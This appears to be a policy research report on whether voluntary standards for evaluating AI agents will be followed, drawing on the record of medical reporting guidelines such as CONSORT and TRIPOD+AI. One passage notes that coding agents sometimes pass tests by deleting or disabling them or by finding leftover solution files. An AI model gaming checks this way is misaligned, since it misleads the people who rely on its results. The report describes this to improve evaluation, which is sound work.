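# Will voluntary standards for evaluating AI agents be followed?

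## What are AI agent evaluation standards, and what counts as following one?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a web browser or a terminal. An agent evaluation uses a set of tasks to test what an agent can do or how safely it does it. Developers publish evaluation results when they release a model. Buyers read them to choose between products, and governments read them for signs that a model could help somebody make a weapon or break into a network.

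Test results depend heavily on how the tester sets up the test, and testers have mostly designed and described their tests as they pleased. Evaluation standards, which are published sets of practices for designing, running or reporting tests of AI systems, are an attempt to change that. By late 2026, government institutes, academics and non-profit research groups had written several. The ones described below are voluntary, so a company that ignores them breaks no law. They will change testing only if developers and testers choose to follow them, or if somebody gives them a reason to.

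### One coding agent, several scores

To test a coding agent, for example, an evaluator gives it a task such as fixing a bug in a software project. The agent is a model plus a scaffold, which is the software that turns the model into an agent. The scaffold includes the prompts, the link to the tools (here, a file editor and a terminal), the memory of earlier steps, and the rules for handling failed steps. A budget caps how many steps the agent may take or how much text it may generate. When the agent stops, a grader determines whether it succeeded, usually by running software tests on the edited code, but sometimes by having another language model judge the result.

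Now suppose there are 100 such tasks (the numbers here are invented). The agent solves 30 of them every time, another 40 on half of its attempts, and the last 30 never. With one attempt per task, it will solve about 50. If the tester allows four attempts and counts a task as solved when any of them succeeds, a measure that evaluators call pass@4, the expected score is 30 + 40 × (1 − 1/2⁴) = 67.5. If the tester requires success on all four attempts, it is 30 + 40 × 1/2⁴ = 32.5. A firm that wants to leave the agent unsupervised should care about the 32.5, while someone who worries that a patient attacker could get the agent to work should care about the 67.5. A headline score of 67.5% is of little use to either of them without the number of attempts.

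The scaffold matters in the same way. Say the developer changes it so that the agent runs the project's own tests before handing in its work and gets a chance to repair what fails. If that lifts success on the 40 uncertain tasks from a half to three quarters, the one-attempt score goes from 50 to 60. (A scaffold with retries built in is also a way of giving the agent more attempts while reporting only one, so a reader who knows the number of attempts but not the scaffold still doesn't know very much.)

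The score also depends on the grader, because agents sometimes pass a test by deleting or disabling it. This is one of the loopholes that models exploit listed in *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes. Others include looking up answers online and finding solution files left in the test environment. If the agent deleted or disabled the tests in five of its 50 successes, a grader that runs whatever tests remain will report 50 successes, and one that first restores the original tests will report 45.

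Real cases of this kind are easiest to find in plain question answering, which has no scaffold and less to vary. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that nominally identical evaluations can differ by as much as 20 percentage points. Researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed conflicting scores for the same LLaMA model on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. After a long investigation, they traced the conflict to different harnesses, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks the answers. This does not look like an isolated case, since Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, found that scores diverged beyond a 5% threshold in 51.9% of the groups of results that several organisations had reported. Agents add tools, budgets and scaffolds, so their scores probably vary more.

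Making everyone use the same settings works for grading, but less well for prompts and scaffolds. The network advises always using the same graders and scoring criteria for all the models being compared. A prompt that suits one model, however, may understate what another can do, and a tester who wants to know the most a model can do has to put effort into drawing it out, which evaluators call elicitation. Testers therefore have to make some choices case by case, and a standard can at minimum require them to record those choices.

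### Who has written what

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is responsible for this work. CAISI is part of NIST, the federal agency for measurement and standards. On 30 January 2026 it released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The draft covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agent systems, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). It is intended mainly for technical staff who run such tests at developers, companies that deploy AI and outside evaluators. Its three parts cover setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, implementing and running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. CAISI took comments until 31 March and asked, among other things, which of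 the draft's practices were existing best practice and which were still emerging.

AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. When the international network published its own guidance in July 2026, it linked to the initial public draft, and CAISI, which founded the network, would presumably have told the other members about a newer version. No final version seems to have come out since.

At least one comment on the draft bears directly on agents. *NIST benchmark reliability* urges NIST to make reliability a separate objective of evaluation, arguing that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. In the example above, this is the difference between 50 and 32.5. The draft's introduction focuses on measuring capabilities, and an evaluator with that focus could report only the 50.

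CAISI has a second project, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), announced in February. It has three pillars: supporting industry-led standards for agents, encouraging open protocols through which agents can work together, and funding research into agent security and identity (for instance, how a website can know whose agent it is dealing with). Under the research pillar, NIST plans security evaluations to inform protocol development and consumer comparison. This work is useful, but most of it concerns how agents should connect and identify themselves, and it does not explain how to test a coding agent.

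The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science succeeded the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In February 2026 it published a short list of points on which its members agreed. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* presented these as key practices for measuring AI capabilities. According to UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the members agreed that evaluators should fix their objectives before they start, and should report their methods and choices so that others can repeat the work. The members left open how flexible a reporting template should be and how to test whole systems as opposed to bare models, which is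 an awkward gap for agents because an agent is a whole system.

The fuller guidance of July 2026 is for third-party evaluators, who test systems that someone else developed. It says that evaluators who adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model should do so on one part of the questions, typically 70 to 80%, and take the final score from a separate part that nobody looked at during tuning. The network calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. Evaluators should also run several trials per question and report a measure of uncertainty with the result. If a language model does the grading, they should check a sample of its grades against human ones. They should keep full logs and record the model version, the provider that served it and the exact version of the test code. They should also read transcripts, especially those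 that are unusual or show failures. If a model's output mentions that it may be in a test, the evaluator should report that too.

Nearly all of this would improve a test of a coding agent, and the network acknowledges that many of its practices carry over. But it places agentic evaluations out of scope because they raise further problems, such as how to design scaffolds and configure sandboxes (the sealed-off environments in which agents run). It refers readers elsewhere for those. UK AISI wrote in July that the members would move on to further best practices, with particular attention to agentic capabilities. At that point, the ten governments and blocs had planned joint guidance on testing agents but had not yet issued it.

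The documents to which the network refers its readers include the *Example Protocol for AI Agent Evaluations* by METR, a non-profit that tests the most capable AI models, and the paper by Zhu and colleagues that introduced the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for people who build agent benchmarks. METR's document deals with agents directly, which most official texts do not. But its uptake is hard to measure because it is an example. An evaluator who adapts it to a new case has not clearly departed from it, and it is hard to say how much of it someone has followed.

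### STREAM, a standard that a reader can score

STREAM, short for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports", is by contrast a list of questions that a reader can answer by checking a model report. Developers publish these reports, which many companies call system cards or model cards, to describe a model's tests and risks. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out the standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They come mostly from research organisations, including METR, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and they consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, academia and AI companies. They based STREAM partly on medicine's reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a report on a given kind of study should contain. One of these, CONSORT, has long covered clinical trials.

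The criteria fall into six groups.

1. Threat relevance. The developer explains which capability and which threat the test bears on, states what result would rule the dangerous capability in or out, and shows a sample question with a response.
2. Test construction, grading and scoring. The report gives the number and type of questions, the scoring method, and how the developer drew up the grading criteria and controlled their quality. If people did the grading, it describes who they were, how they worked and how far they agreed. If a model did it, it names the model and any changes made to it, describes the process, and states whether anyone compared its verdicts with those of human or other automated graders.
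3. Model elicitation. The report names the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active during the test, and the techniques that the testers used to draw out its performance.
4. Model performance. Representative figures such as the mean and the maximum belong here, with a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under alternative conditions.
5. Baseline performance. If the developer compares the model with people, the reader learns who they were and how the developer recruited them, how well they did, how their test differed from the model's, and how the testers drew out their best work. If there is no human comparison, the developer explains why and offers another yardstick.
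6. Results interpretation. The developer states an overall conclusion about capability or risk and connects it to the evidence, names the findings that would have overturned it and whether it registered them in advance, predicts near-term performance, states how much time there was to interpret the results before deployment, and describes notable disagreements about what they meant.

This list covers all the hidden choices in the coding example, with the grader in the second group, the scaffold in the third and the number of runs in the fourth. But version 1 of STREAM covers only benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to areas such as cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward. That is plausible for the general criteria, but a version for agents would presumably also need items on tools, budgets and sandboxes, which a test made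 of written questions doesn't need.

Some of the criteria are easy to meet, such as reporting how many questions a test had. The sixth group is harder, because a company that reports internal disagreement about a model's dangers, or admits that its staff had three days to look at the results, gives its critics something to use against it. Adherence will probably be lowest there. Publishing can also do harm if a would-be poisoner learns from it what the model is good at. For such cases, McCaslin and colleagues let the developer leave out the sensitive details if an independent third party sees them and the report includes a statement from that party.

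STREAM measures only the quality of reporting, so a developer could run a weak test, describe it completely and get full marks. A better test can also be poorly reported. For its o3 model, OpenAI took ProtocolQA, a published benchmark on laboratory protocols, and turned its multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones to make the test harder and more realistic. McCaslin and colleagues accept that such changes can make a test more valuable, but object that outsiders can't understand them without good documentation. A full report does give outsiders a chance to notice that a test was weak. STREAM scores for actual model reports appear later, in the discussion of company conduct.

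### Do the experts agree?

Specialists agree on enough of what good evaluation practice is to have produced joint guidance, so any low uptake would need an explanation beyond disagreement among them. The monthly newsletter AI Evaluation Digest reported in its *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) that Evals-Consensus, an initiative that began in early 2026, was running a Delphi study of evaluation practices. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts rates a list of proposals anonymously, sees how the others rated them, and rates again, usually over several rounds. The study had a protocol registered in advance and participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. By June, Evals-Consensus had launched its guidance on how to construct, document, maintain, use and report evaluations, along with a public statement signed by individuals and organisations around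 the world, according to the newsletter's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

AI Evaluation Digest took the signatures as a sign of support across sectors. They are weak evidence about future behaviour, because signing a statement or rating a practice as good takes little effort, and because people who volunteer for a consensus exercise on evaluation are probably keener on careful evaluation than the colleagues who will have to do the work.

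### Endorsement, adherence and full compliance

What counts as following a standard depends partly on what the standard requires. It can require people to run a test well, as when the international network tells evaluators to keep the questions they use for tuning separate from those in the final test. It can require them to report a test fully, which is all that STREAM does. Or it can require them to act on the result, for example by holding a model back. Neither STREAM nor the network's guidance requires action, and the network's guidance doesn't even cover how to interpret results. Promises to act appear mainly in safety frameworks, the policies in which developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them.

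These demands also differ in how easily an outsider can check them. Anyone with a copy of a model report can check the reporting. Checking how the developer ran the test requires logs or access to the model, and checking whether the result changed a decision requires knowing what happened inside the company. Most studies of uptake, in medicine as in AI, therefore measure reporting, and their results can look good even when the other demands go unmet.

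Uptake of a standard includes endorsement and adherence. Endorsement is a public statement by a journal, company or other body that it supports a standard or asks others to follow it. The signatures under the Evals-Consensus statement are endorsements. Adherence is the share of a standard's items that a report or test satisfies, as judged by someone who checks. If 20 items of a checklist apply to a model report and a reader finds that it satisfies 12 of them, adherence is 60%. Checking matters because a developer may think it has described its methods "in sufficient detail" (STREAM's phrase for elicitation) when someone trying to repeat the test would disagree.

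Full compliance means satisfying every item that applies, and it is much rarer than average adherence suggests. If developers satisfy each of 20 items 90% of the time, and lapses on different items are independent, average adherence is 90%, but the share of reports with no lapses is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Real lapses cluster in careless reports, so the true share would be higher, but the two figures can still give opposite impressions of the same reports.

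Following only part of a standard can be reasonable. The network admits that evaluators with small budgets may have to choose among its recommendations, and that it is still an open question which ones they should put first. An evaluator who follows half of them could be following the most important half. But nobody can tell without an agreed order of importance, and a developer that skips the items it finds embarrassing can also claim to be setting priorities.

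The value of following a standard depends on how good the standard is. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independent third-party evaluations in a document called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that AEF-1's check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. If he is right, an evaluator could pass the check while negotiating a salary with the company whose model they are evaluating.

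Enforcement, which means checking adherence and attaching a consequence to failure, might move people from endorsing a standard to following it. It usually needs a gatekeeper, a body that can withhold something the reporting party wants, such as publication, money, market access or a place in a ranking. A medical journal, for example, can reject a researcher's paper. None of the standards above has a gatekeeper. CAISI describes the adoption of its practices as voluntary, and McCaslin and colleagues can score a model report but cannot stop a company from releasing the model.

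Endorsing a standard takes little effort, and there is already a fair amount of endorsement. The rest of this report is about how far adherence and full compliance fall short of endorsement, and what has narrowed those gaps. Medical journals have been producing evidence on this for decades.

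## How often do researchers follow guidelines that journals endorse?

Researchers usually follow only part of a guideline. In the audits described below, the average report satisfies from under 30% to about 90% of the checklist items, depending on the audit, and almost no report satisfies all of them. Reports in journals that endorse a guideline tend to be more complete than reports elsewhere, but it is hard to say how much of the difference the endorsement causes.

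### How CONSORT spread

CONSORT, the guideline for randomised trials, has the longest record. In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get the new treatment and which get something else, so that the two groups start out alike. This works only if the doctor who enrols patients cannot find out which group the next one will join. A doctor who knows that the next place is in the placebo group may save it for a healthier patient, and the groups will then differ before treatment starts. Trialists guard against this with allocation concealment, for example by using sealed, numbered envelopes. If a report doesn't mention allocation concealment, readers cannot tell how far to trust the comparison.

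Efforts to get such details published accelerated in the early 1990s. According to *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), two 1994 initiatives, SORT and Asilomar, led to the first CONSORT statement in 1996. Trialists, statisticians, epidemiologists and journal editors wrote it. Revisions followed in 2001, 2010 and 2025, and the current version has a 30-item checklist and a diagram of how participants moved through a trial.

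By 2012 more than 600 journals had endorsed CONSORT, as had the main international associations of medical editors. That count comes from Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012), in *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting*, the short version of a review for Cochrane, an organisation that gathers and weighs medical evidence. Leading journals took it up slowly. Shamseer, Hopewell and colleagues (2016), in *Update on the endorsement of CONSORT by high impact factor journals*, read the instructions to authors of 168 such journals in 2014, 18 years after the first version of CONSORT. They found that 63% mentioned it, up from 22% in a 2003 survey and 38% in a 2007 survey.

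Few voluntary standards have had better conditions than this one. Journal editors helped to write it, and journals decide which trials they publish.

### What an endorsement commits a journal to

Endorsing a guideline often commits a journal to very little. Turner and colleagues counted a journal as an endorser if it published an editorial supporting CONSORT, recommended or required CONSORT in its instructions to authors, or required authors to submit a completed checklist or flow diagram. A journal that once ran a favourable editorial therefore counts the same as one that sends back every manuscript that lacks a checklist. None of these criteria requires anyone at the journal to compare the checklist with the manuscript. Turner and colleagues left enforcement out of their analysis because they found too little information about it.

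The wording of the instructions varies just as much. Of the 106 journals in the 2014 survey that mentioned CONSORT, 44 required authors to use it, 56 recommended it, and six used wording too vague to classify. Only 38 of the 168 journals surveyed required a completed checklist. Eleven referred authors to the 2001 version, which the 2010 version had replaced, and two to the 1996 original.

Journals also do not always tell authors which guidelines they have endorsed. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research by journals* (Wang, Wolfram and Gilbert, 2024) examined 559 journals from 11 prominent publishers. Of these, 177 (31.7%) were on the public endorsement list of at least one of four guidelines: CONSORT, ARRIVE for animal research, PRISMA for systematic reviews and SPIRIT for trial protocols. In their instructions to authors, 410 journals (73%) mentioned at least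 one of these four or a fifth guideline, for case reports.

Journals listed as endorsing a guideline do not always mention it in their instructions to authors. Of the 90 journals on CONSORT's list, 73 mentioned CONSORT, but only 10 of the 47 on PRISMA's list mentioned PRISMA. Five journals had published the guideline for case reports, and four of them, including *BMJ Case Reports*, did not mention it in their instructions. A count of endorsers can therefore be far too high or far too low, depending on whether one wants to know which journals signed up or which tell authors about the guideline.

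Wang and colleagues also looked for evidence that anyone checks whether articles follow the guidelines, using the peer reviewers' reports that some journals publish. At *BMC Medicine*, which endorses CONSORT, four of 331 reviewer reports mentioned it, as did 20 of 326 at *PLOS Medicine*. Many of those articles were presumably not trials, so the rate would be well below 100% even if reviewers mentioned CONSORT whenever it applied, and editorial staff may check things that reviewers don't. At *Trials*, which publishes many protocols, 45% of reviewer reports mentioned SPIRIT, so reviewers can mention a guideline regularly, at least at a specialised journal.

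### Are reports in endorsing journals more complete?

Trial reports in journals that endorse the CONSORT reporting guideline follow it more closely than reports in other journals, by a modest margin on most items and a larger one on a few. Turner and colleagues collected 50 evaluations of how well trial reports followed the 1996 or 2001 version of CONSORT, covering 16,604 trials. They looked at 27 outcomes: the 22 items of the 2001 checklist, four sub-items on blinding (who knew which patient got which treatment), and a total score. Reports in endorsing journals did better on 25 of the 27. Only five of those differences were statistically significant at the 1% level, a strict threshold that Turner and colleagues chose because many of the evaluations were weak.

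The five were allocation concealment, the method of generating the random sequence, the calculation of the sample size, the scientific rationale in the introduction, and the total score. Reports in endorsing journals had total scores about two thirds of a standard deviation higher. The relative improvement for the introduction was only 7%, and it was no longer statistically significant when Turner and colleagues excluded evaluations that did not strictly fit their definition of endorsement. Both groups described the treatments equally completely, and reports in endorsing journals described who could take part very slightly less well.

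The evidence is weaker than it looks from the total of 16,604 trials, because each comparison between endorsing and other journals used only a fraction of them. The largest comparison, on allocation concealment, used 16 evaluations covering 2,396 trials. The typical outcome had six evaluations, and their results often disagreed. Three members of the review team also led the CONSORT group, although the team concluded only that endorsement "may benefit" reporting.

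Among the significant items, allocation concealment showed the largest improvement, with a relative risk of 1.81 (99% confidence interval 1.25 to 2.61). A relative risk is one rate divided by another, so reports in endorsing journals were 1.81 times as likely to describe the precaution adequately. If 25% of reports in other journals described it adequately, the rate in endorsing journals would be 25% × 1.81, or about 45%, and more than half of their reports still would not describe it adequately. At the ends of the confidence interval, the rate would be 31% or 65%.

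The real rates were close to this illustration, at 45% in endorsing journals and 22% in the others, according to Shamseer and colleagues. (Their ratio is about 2 rather than 1.81 because the review pooled the ratios of separate evaluations.) So most trial reports in journals that had endorsed CONSORT did not adequately describe a basic safeguard against bias.

Endorsement may not have caused the increase from 22% to 45%. Journals with more money and staff can employ statistical editors, and they attract large trials with professional statisticians on the team. The trial reports they publish would be more complete even without CONSORT, and these journals may also be quicker to endorse a respected guideline.

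An invented example shows how large a difference staffing alone could produce. Suppose that well-staffed journals publish details of allocation concealment in 50% of their reports, other journals do so in 20%, and endorsement has no effect. If 80% of the reports in endorsing journals come from well-staffed ones, the rate in endorsing journals is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 20% = 44%. If only 20% of the reports in non-endorsing journals come from well-staffed ones, the rate there is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 20% = 26%. The relative risk is then about 1.7, nearly the figure in the review.

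Eleven of the evaluations compared the same journals before and after they endorsed CONSORT, which removes some of this problem. But reporting was improving anyway, so a journal's reporting could be better after endorsement for that reason alone. Also, 15 of the 27 outcomes had fewer than five such evaluations. None of the 50 evaluations was randomised, and Hopewell and colleagues, who wrote the 2025 update, concede that a causal effect "cannot be proven".

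Endorsement probably helps somewhat, but the review cannot establish how much. The clearest gains were on technical items that CONSORT had emphasized, such as concealment and sequence generation, and there was no gain on describing the treatments, which any decent editor would ask for. This pattern could reflect a real effect of endorsement. However, a statistical editor would also produce gains on the technical items, and most reports probably described the treatments already, which left little room for improvement. Experiments that assign journal procedures at random, covered in the next section, are better suited to the question.

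### Switched outcomes at five leading journals

All of these evaluations scored only the text of the reports. A group at Oxford also checked reports against what the researchers had planned, then asked the journals to correct the discrepancies.

Before a trial starts, researchers are supposed to state which outcomes they will measure and which one is primary. Otherwise, they could choose outcomes after seeing the results and report an effect that arose by chance. If they test a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, using the usual 5% threshold for significance, the probability that at least one outcome looks significant is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. CONSORT allows researchers to change their outcomes, but they must declare and explain the changes in their report.

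*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five prominent journals published over six weeks in late 2015. All five journals were on CONSORT's list of endorsers. The team compared the outcomes in each report with those in the trial's protocol or, if no protocol from before the trial was available, in a public trial registry. The reports correctly presented 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, or 5.4 per trial.

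Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies that breached CONSORT. The team wrote a letter to the journal about each of the 58, within the journal's deadline and word limit, and the journals published 23.

| Journal | Trials checked | Planned primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
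| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |

The *BMJ* posted the letters it received only as online comments, though it also issued a formal correction to one trial. *The Lancet* printed most of the letters it received, but took an average of 150 days to do so.

The editors' replies explain much of why trial reports depart from a guideline that the journals endorse. The *New England Journal of Medicine* wrote that "we do not, and never have, required authors to comply with CONSORT", and that it found some aspects of the guideline useful. It also said that it lacked the space to report every outcome, although its reports had included an average of 2.9 undeclared new outcomes, and that interested readers could compare the documents for themselves. That comparison had taken the team between one and seven hours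 per trial. *JAMA* said that it would not ordinarily consider letters that merely pointed out unpublished secondary outcomes, and that errors in a registry were more a matter for the people who run it.

*Annals* gave the most substantial defence. Its editors argued that researchers sometimes plan the wrong outcome, that registry entries are often vague or out of date, and that pre-specification, though important, "is not an altar at which to worship". They have a point, since a trial can improve on its plan. But CONSORT allows changes only if the report discloses them, and *Annals* reports declared just 6% of their new outcomes as new. The editors also preferred protocols to registries, yet none of the five *Annals* trials had a publicly available protocol from before the trial began. In April 2016 *Annals* began requiring protocols that it could publish alongside trials. It told journalists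 that it had planned the change before the complaints.

Researchers were no better informed than editors. In a companion paper, also called *COMPare* (2019), Goldacre and colleagues analysed 20 trial teams' replies to the published letters and judged that nearly all contained inaccurate or problematic statements. For example, several teams thought it was enough to settle the outcomes before anyone analysed the data, but CONSORT requires researchers to report any change to the outcomes made after the trial began.

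Goldacre and colleagues were judging a dispute they were part of, so there is reason to be cautious about their reading of the letters. Their counts are more reliable. They posted their coding of every outcome online during the dispute, and editors and trialists with a strong motive to find mistakes found two among 756 discrepancies. The sample is small, though, especially for the *BMJ* and *Annals*, and the study covers only one part of CONSORT.

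The journal that disowned CONSORT had the best record on primary outcomes (27 of 28), while the *BMJ*, which engaged with the complaints, had the worst (one of four). These numbers are too small to rank the journals, but a journal's stated attitude to a guideline was a poor predictor of what it printed.

### Has reporting of trials improved since?

Adherence has improved slowly, and from a low base in some places. *A multiyear systematic survey of the quality of reporting for randomised trials* (Bachelet, Navarrete and colleagues, 2021) scored 392 trials in dentistry, neurology and geriatrics from Spanish and Latin American journals. The average score was 12.6 out of 34, and no trial got full marks. The average rose from 10.7 for trials published up to 2010 to 15.3 for those published from 2015 to 2018. Most of these journals are far less prominent than the five that COMPare examined.

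*Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials examining nutritional interventions*, a more recent audit, covers 75 trials in people with mild cognitive impairment. More than 80% of the trials adequately reported seven of the 37 items, including funding, eligibility and the flow of participants. A third described allocation concealment, which has been in CONSORT since its early versions. *Completeness of reporting in abstracts of randomized controlled trials in dental medicine* applied CONSORT's separate checklist for abstracts to 400 abstracts from 2015 to 2023 and found median adherence of 43%. None of the 400 fully described how the researchers randomised participants.

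It is too early to say how often researchers follow the 2025 update, because no large audit of trials written under it seems to have come out yet. A few reviewers have scored trials against the new checklist, but those trials were published before it, so the scores show how far earlier reporting was from the checklist. *The Analgesic Effect of Extended Reality (XR) on Acute and Postoperative Pain* gave a small set of trials in children scores from 72% to 82%. *Platelet-Rich Plasma in Veterinary Orthopedic Surgery* found that none of a handful of trials in dogs satisfied every item and none reported allocation concealment.

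### CONSORT-AI: high averages and missing version numbers

Guidelines for medical research on AI systems are more relevant to evaluating AI agents. CONSORT-AI, published in September 2020, adds 14 items to CONSORT for trials in which the treatment involves an AI system, such as software that highlights suspicious spots during a colonoscopy. The new items include the algorithm's version, the handling of poor-quality input data, the analysis of errors, and access to the system or its code.

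Martindale, Llewellyn and colleagues (2024), in *Concordance of randomised controlled trials for artificial intelligence interventions*, scored 65 trials published after the guideline. They found that the median trial satisfied 90% of the 51 items, old and new, but only two trials (3%) satisfied all of them.

The low rate of full compliance is less surprising given the length of the checklist. If every item had 90% adherence and lapses were independent, about 12% of reports would be flawless on a 20-item checklist, but only about 0.5% (0.9⁵¹) on a 51-item one. That would be none or perhaps one of the 65 trials. The actual share was higher because the lapses were concentrated in some trials, with about a quarter scoring below 77%. Full compliance also couldn't exceed 20%, because only 20% of trials stated the algorithm version, the item with the lowest adherence.

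Without the version number, a hospital that wants to buy the software cannot tell whether the trial tested the product now on sale. The version number is also one of the easiest items to report, and disclosing it rarely embarrasses anyone. Part of the shortfall in adherence must therefore come from researchers who have nothing to hide but do not know about the item or do not think of it. STREAM includes the same item for AI developers.

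The 65 trials appeared in 52 journals. Two and a half years after CONSORT-AI was published, only two of those journals required it and one recommended it. Researchers reported using it in ten trials, where median adherence was 96%, against 84% in the 41 trials that mentioned no guideline. Researchers who cite a guideline are probably more careful anyway, so using it may not explain the difference. The same doubt applies to the gap between journals that endorse guidelines and those that don't.

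Martindale and colleagues' figures allow a rough check on that doubt. Thirty of the trials were in journals that required the 2010 version of CONSORT, which contains none of the AI items. On the general items, these trials had a median of 92%, against 81% for trials in journals without the requirement. But they also did better on the AI items, by 86% to 79%, which a CONSORT 2010 requirement does not directly explain. If the second gap reflects better journals and more careful authors, then a good part of the first probably does too. The check is rough because the samples are small and because authors required to use CONSORT may come across CONSORT-AI while looking for it.

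The newest audit, *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), found much lower compliance. It examined 74 reports of trials that tested generative AI for medical purposes, nearly all of it chatbots and other tools built on language models. Of the 14 AI items, the reports satisfied about 49% of those that applied. Rates ranged from 98.6% for stating the intended use in the title or abstract to zero for the handling of poor-quality input. The rate for the version item was 23%, about the same as in the older trials.

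Some of the drop from 86% to 49% comes from stricter scoring. Ko and colleagues broke each item into questions and gave credit only if the report answered every applicable one. For the version item, for instance, a report also had to say whether the version had changed during the trial. When they gave partial credit instead, adherence to the item on how the input data were acquired and selected rose from 12% to 46%. They also excluded items that did not apply, which Martindale and colleagues had counted as satisfied. Adherence figures should therefore be quoted with their scoring rule, just as benchmark scores should be quoted with the number of attempts.

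The low adherence is also partly due to the checklist. Ko and colleagues point out that its items on input data suit medical images, whose resolution and format a researcher can check. In a chatbot trial, participants type the input as they go. CONSORT-AI has no item for the system prompt, the standing instructions that shape a chatbot's answers, and only 27% of the reports disclosed it. The guideline is six years old. A standard for AI agents could become outdated at least as fast, and auditors would then record low adherence to items that no longer make much sense.

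Nine of the 74 reports cited CONSORT-AI. Those nine met 64% of the applicable items, compared with 47% for the rest. The differences were clearest on the items about access to the system and how people interacted with it. The nine were not significantly better on the item about the system's version.

### TRIPOD+AI: what changed after publication

TRIPOD covers prediction models, which estimate the probability that a patient has or will develop a condition. It dates from 2015, and an update for machine learning, TRIPOD+AI, came out in April 2024. Because that date is recent and precise, researchers can compare papers published just before and just after it.

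Singh (2025), in *Effect of TRIPOD+AI Guidelines on the Reporting Quality*, compared 522 abstracts on AI prediction models in orthopaedics from the 18 months before and the 18 months after the guidelines came out. Nearly all the abstracts already named a performance measure. The share that gave a confidence interval or similar measure of precision went from 18.7% to 16.6%, and the share that gave a study registration went from 0.5% to 1.0%. The share that reported both the sample size and the number of outcome events rose from 33% to 40%, which could be due to chance. No abstract in either period satisfied all four items that Singh checked.

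This is a fair test of what publication alone achieves in a year and a half, but it may understate the guideline's effect. Researchers had written many of the later papers before TRIPOD+AI existed. Singh also scored only the abstracts, which have little room for detail, so the full papers may have improved more.

Other audits of prediction models mostly measure baseline reporting quality. Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, found that machine-learning models satisfied 28% of the TRIPOD+AI items, while conventional statistical models satisfied 38% of the items in the original TRIPOD. Most of these studies date from 2020 and 2021, before TRIPOD+AI existed, but the original TRIPOD was available to everyone. Of the 53 studies, 16 reported adhering to it and seven supplied a completed checklist.

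Scores vary between fields. *Machine learning applications in predicting pharmacological treatment outcomes and responses* reports that the median study satisfied 65% of the TRIPOD+AI criteria, based on 30 studies of oesophageal cancer. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction* reports an average of 60% across 28 studies of people with cancer. For the original TRIPOD, *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* gives a median of 57% across 140 papers in three leading radiology journals. Only six of those papers cited TRIPOD, so researchers may meet more than half of its criteria without ever consulting it. Much of any adherence score reflects ordinary good practice, such as stating the aim of the study, and only adherence beyond that should be credited to the standard.

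The best sign that TRIPOD+AI may have changed what researchers do is that papers citing it share their code more often than papers citing only the original checklist, though most still do not. The original did not mention sharing the code behind a model, while TRIPOD+AI has an item that encourages it. Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026), in *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, used a language model, which they checked against human readers, to review 3,967 studies that cited either guideline, and found that 12% shared their code. Among papers from 2025, 30% of those that cited TRIPOD+AI shared code (30 of 101), compared with 12% of those that cited only the original (42 of 356). The new item may explain only part of this difference, because teams that cite TRIPOD+AI probably do more machine learning, where sharing code is more common.

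Shared code was not always usable. Of the 380 code repositories that Sounack and colleagues could examine, 22% specified which versions of other software the code needed, and 4% contained tests. Rates of code sharing differed much more between journals than between guidelines. At *npj Digital Medicine*, whose editors reserve the right to decline a manuscript if important code is unavailable, 16 of 28 papers shared their code. No papers shared code at 17 of the 71 journals with more than ten papers in the sample.

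## Which changes at journals improved adherence?

Adherence rose clearly when someone who knew the guideline checked each manuscript against it and told the authors what was missing while the editor could still reject the paper. Asking authors to fill in a checklist or peer reviewers to keep one in mind had little effect. Tools that prompt people as they write a first draft worked well in tests on students, but it is unclear how much they would help practising researchers.

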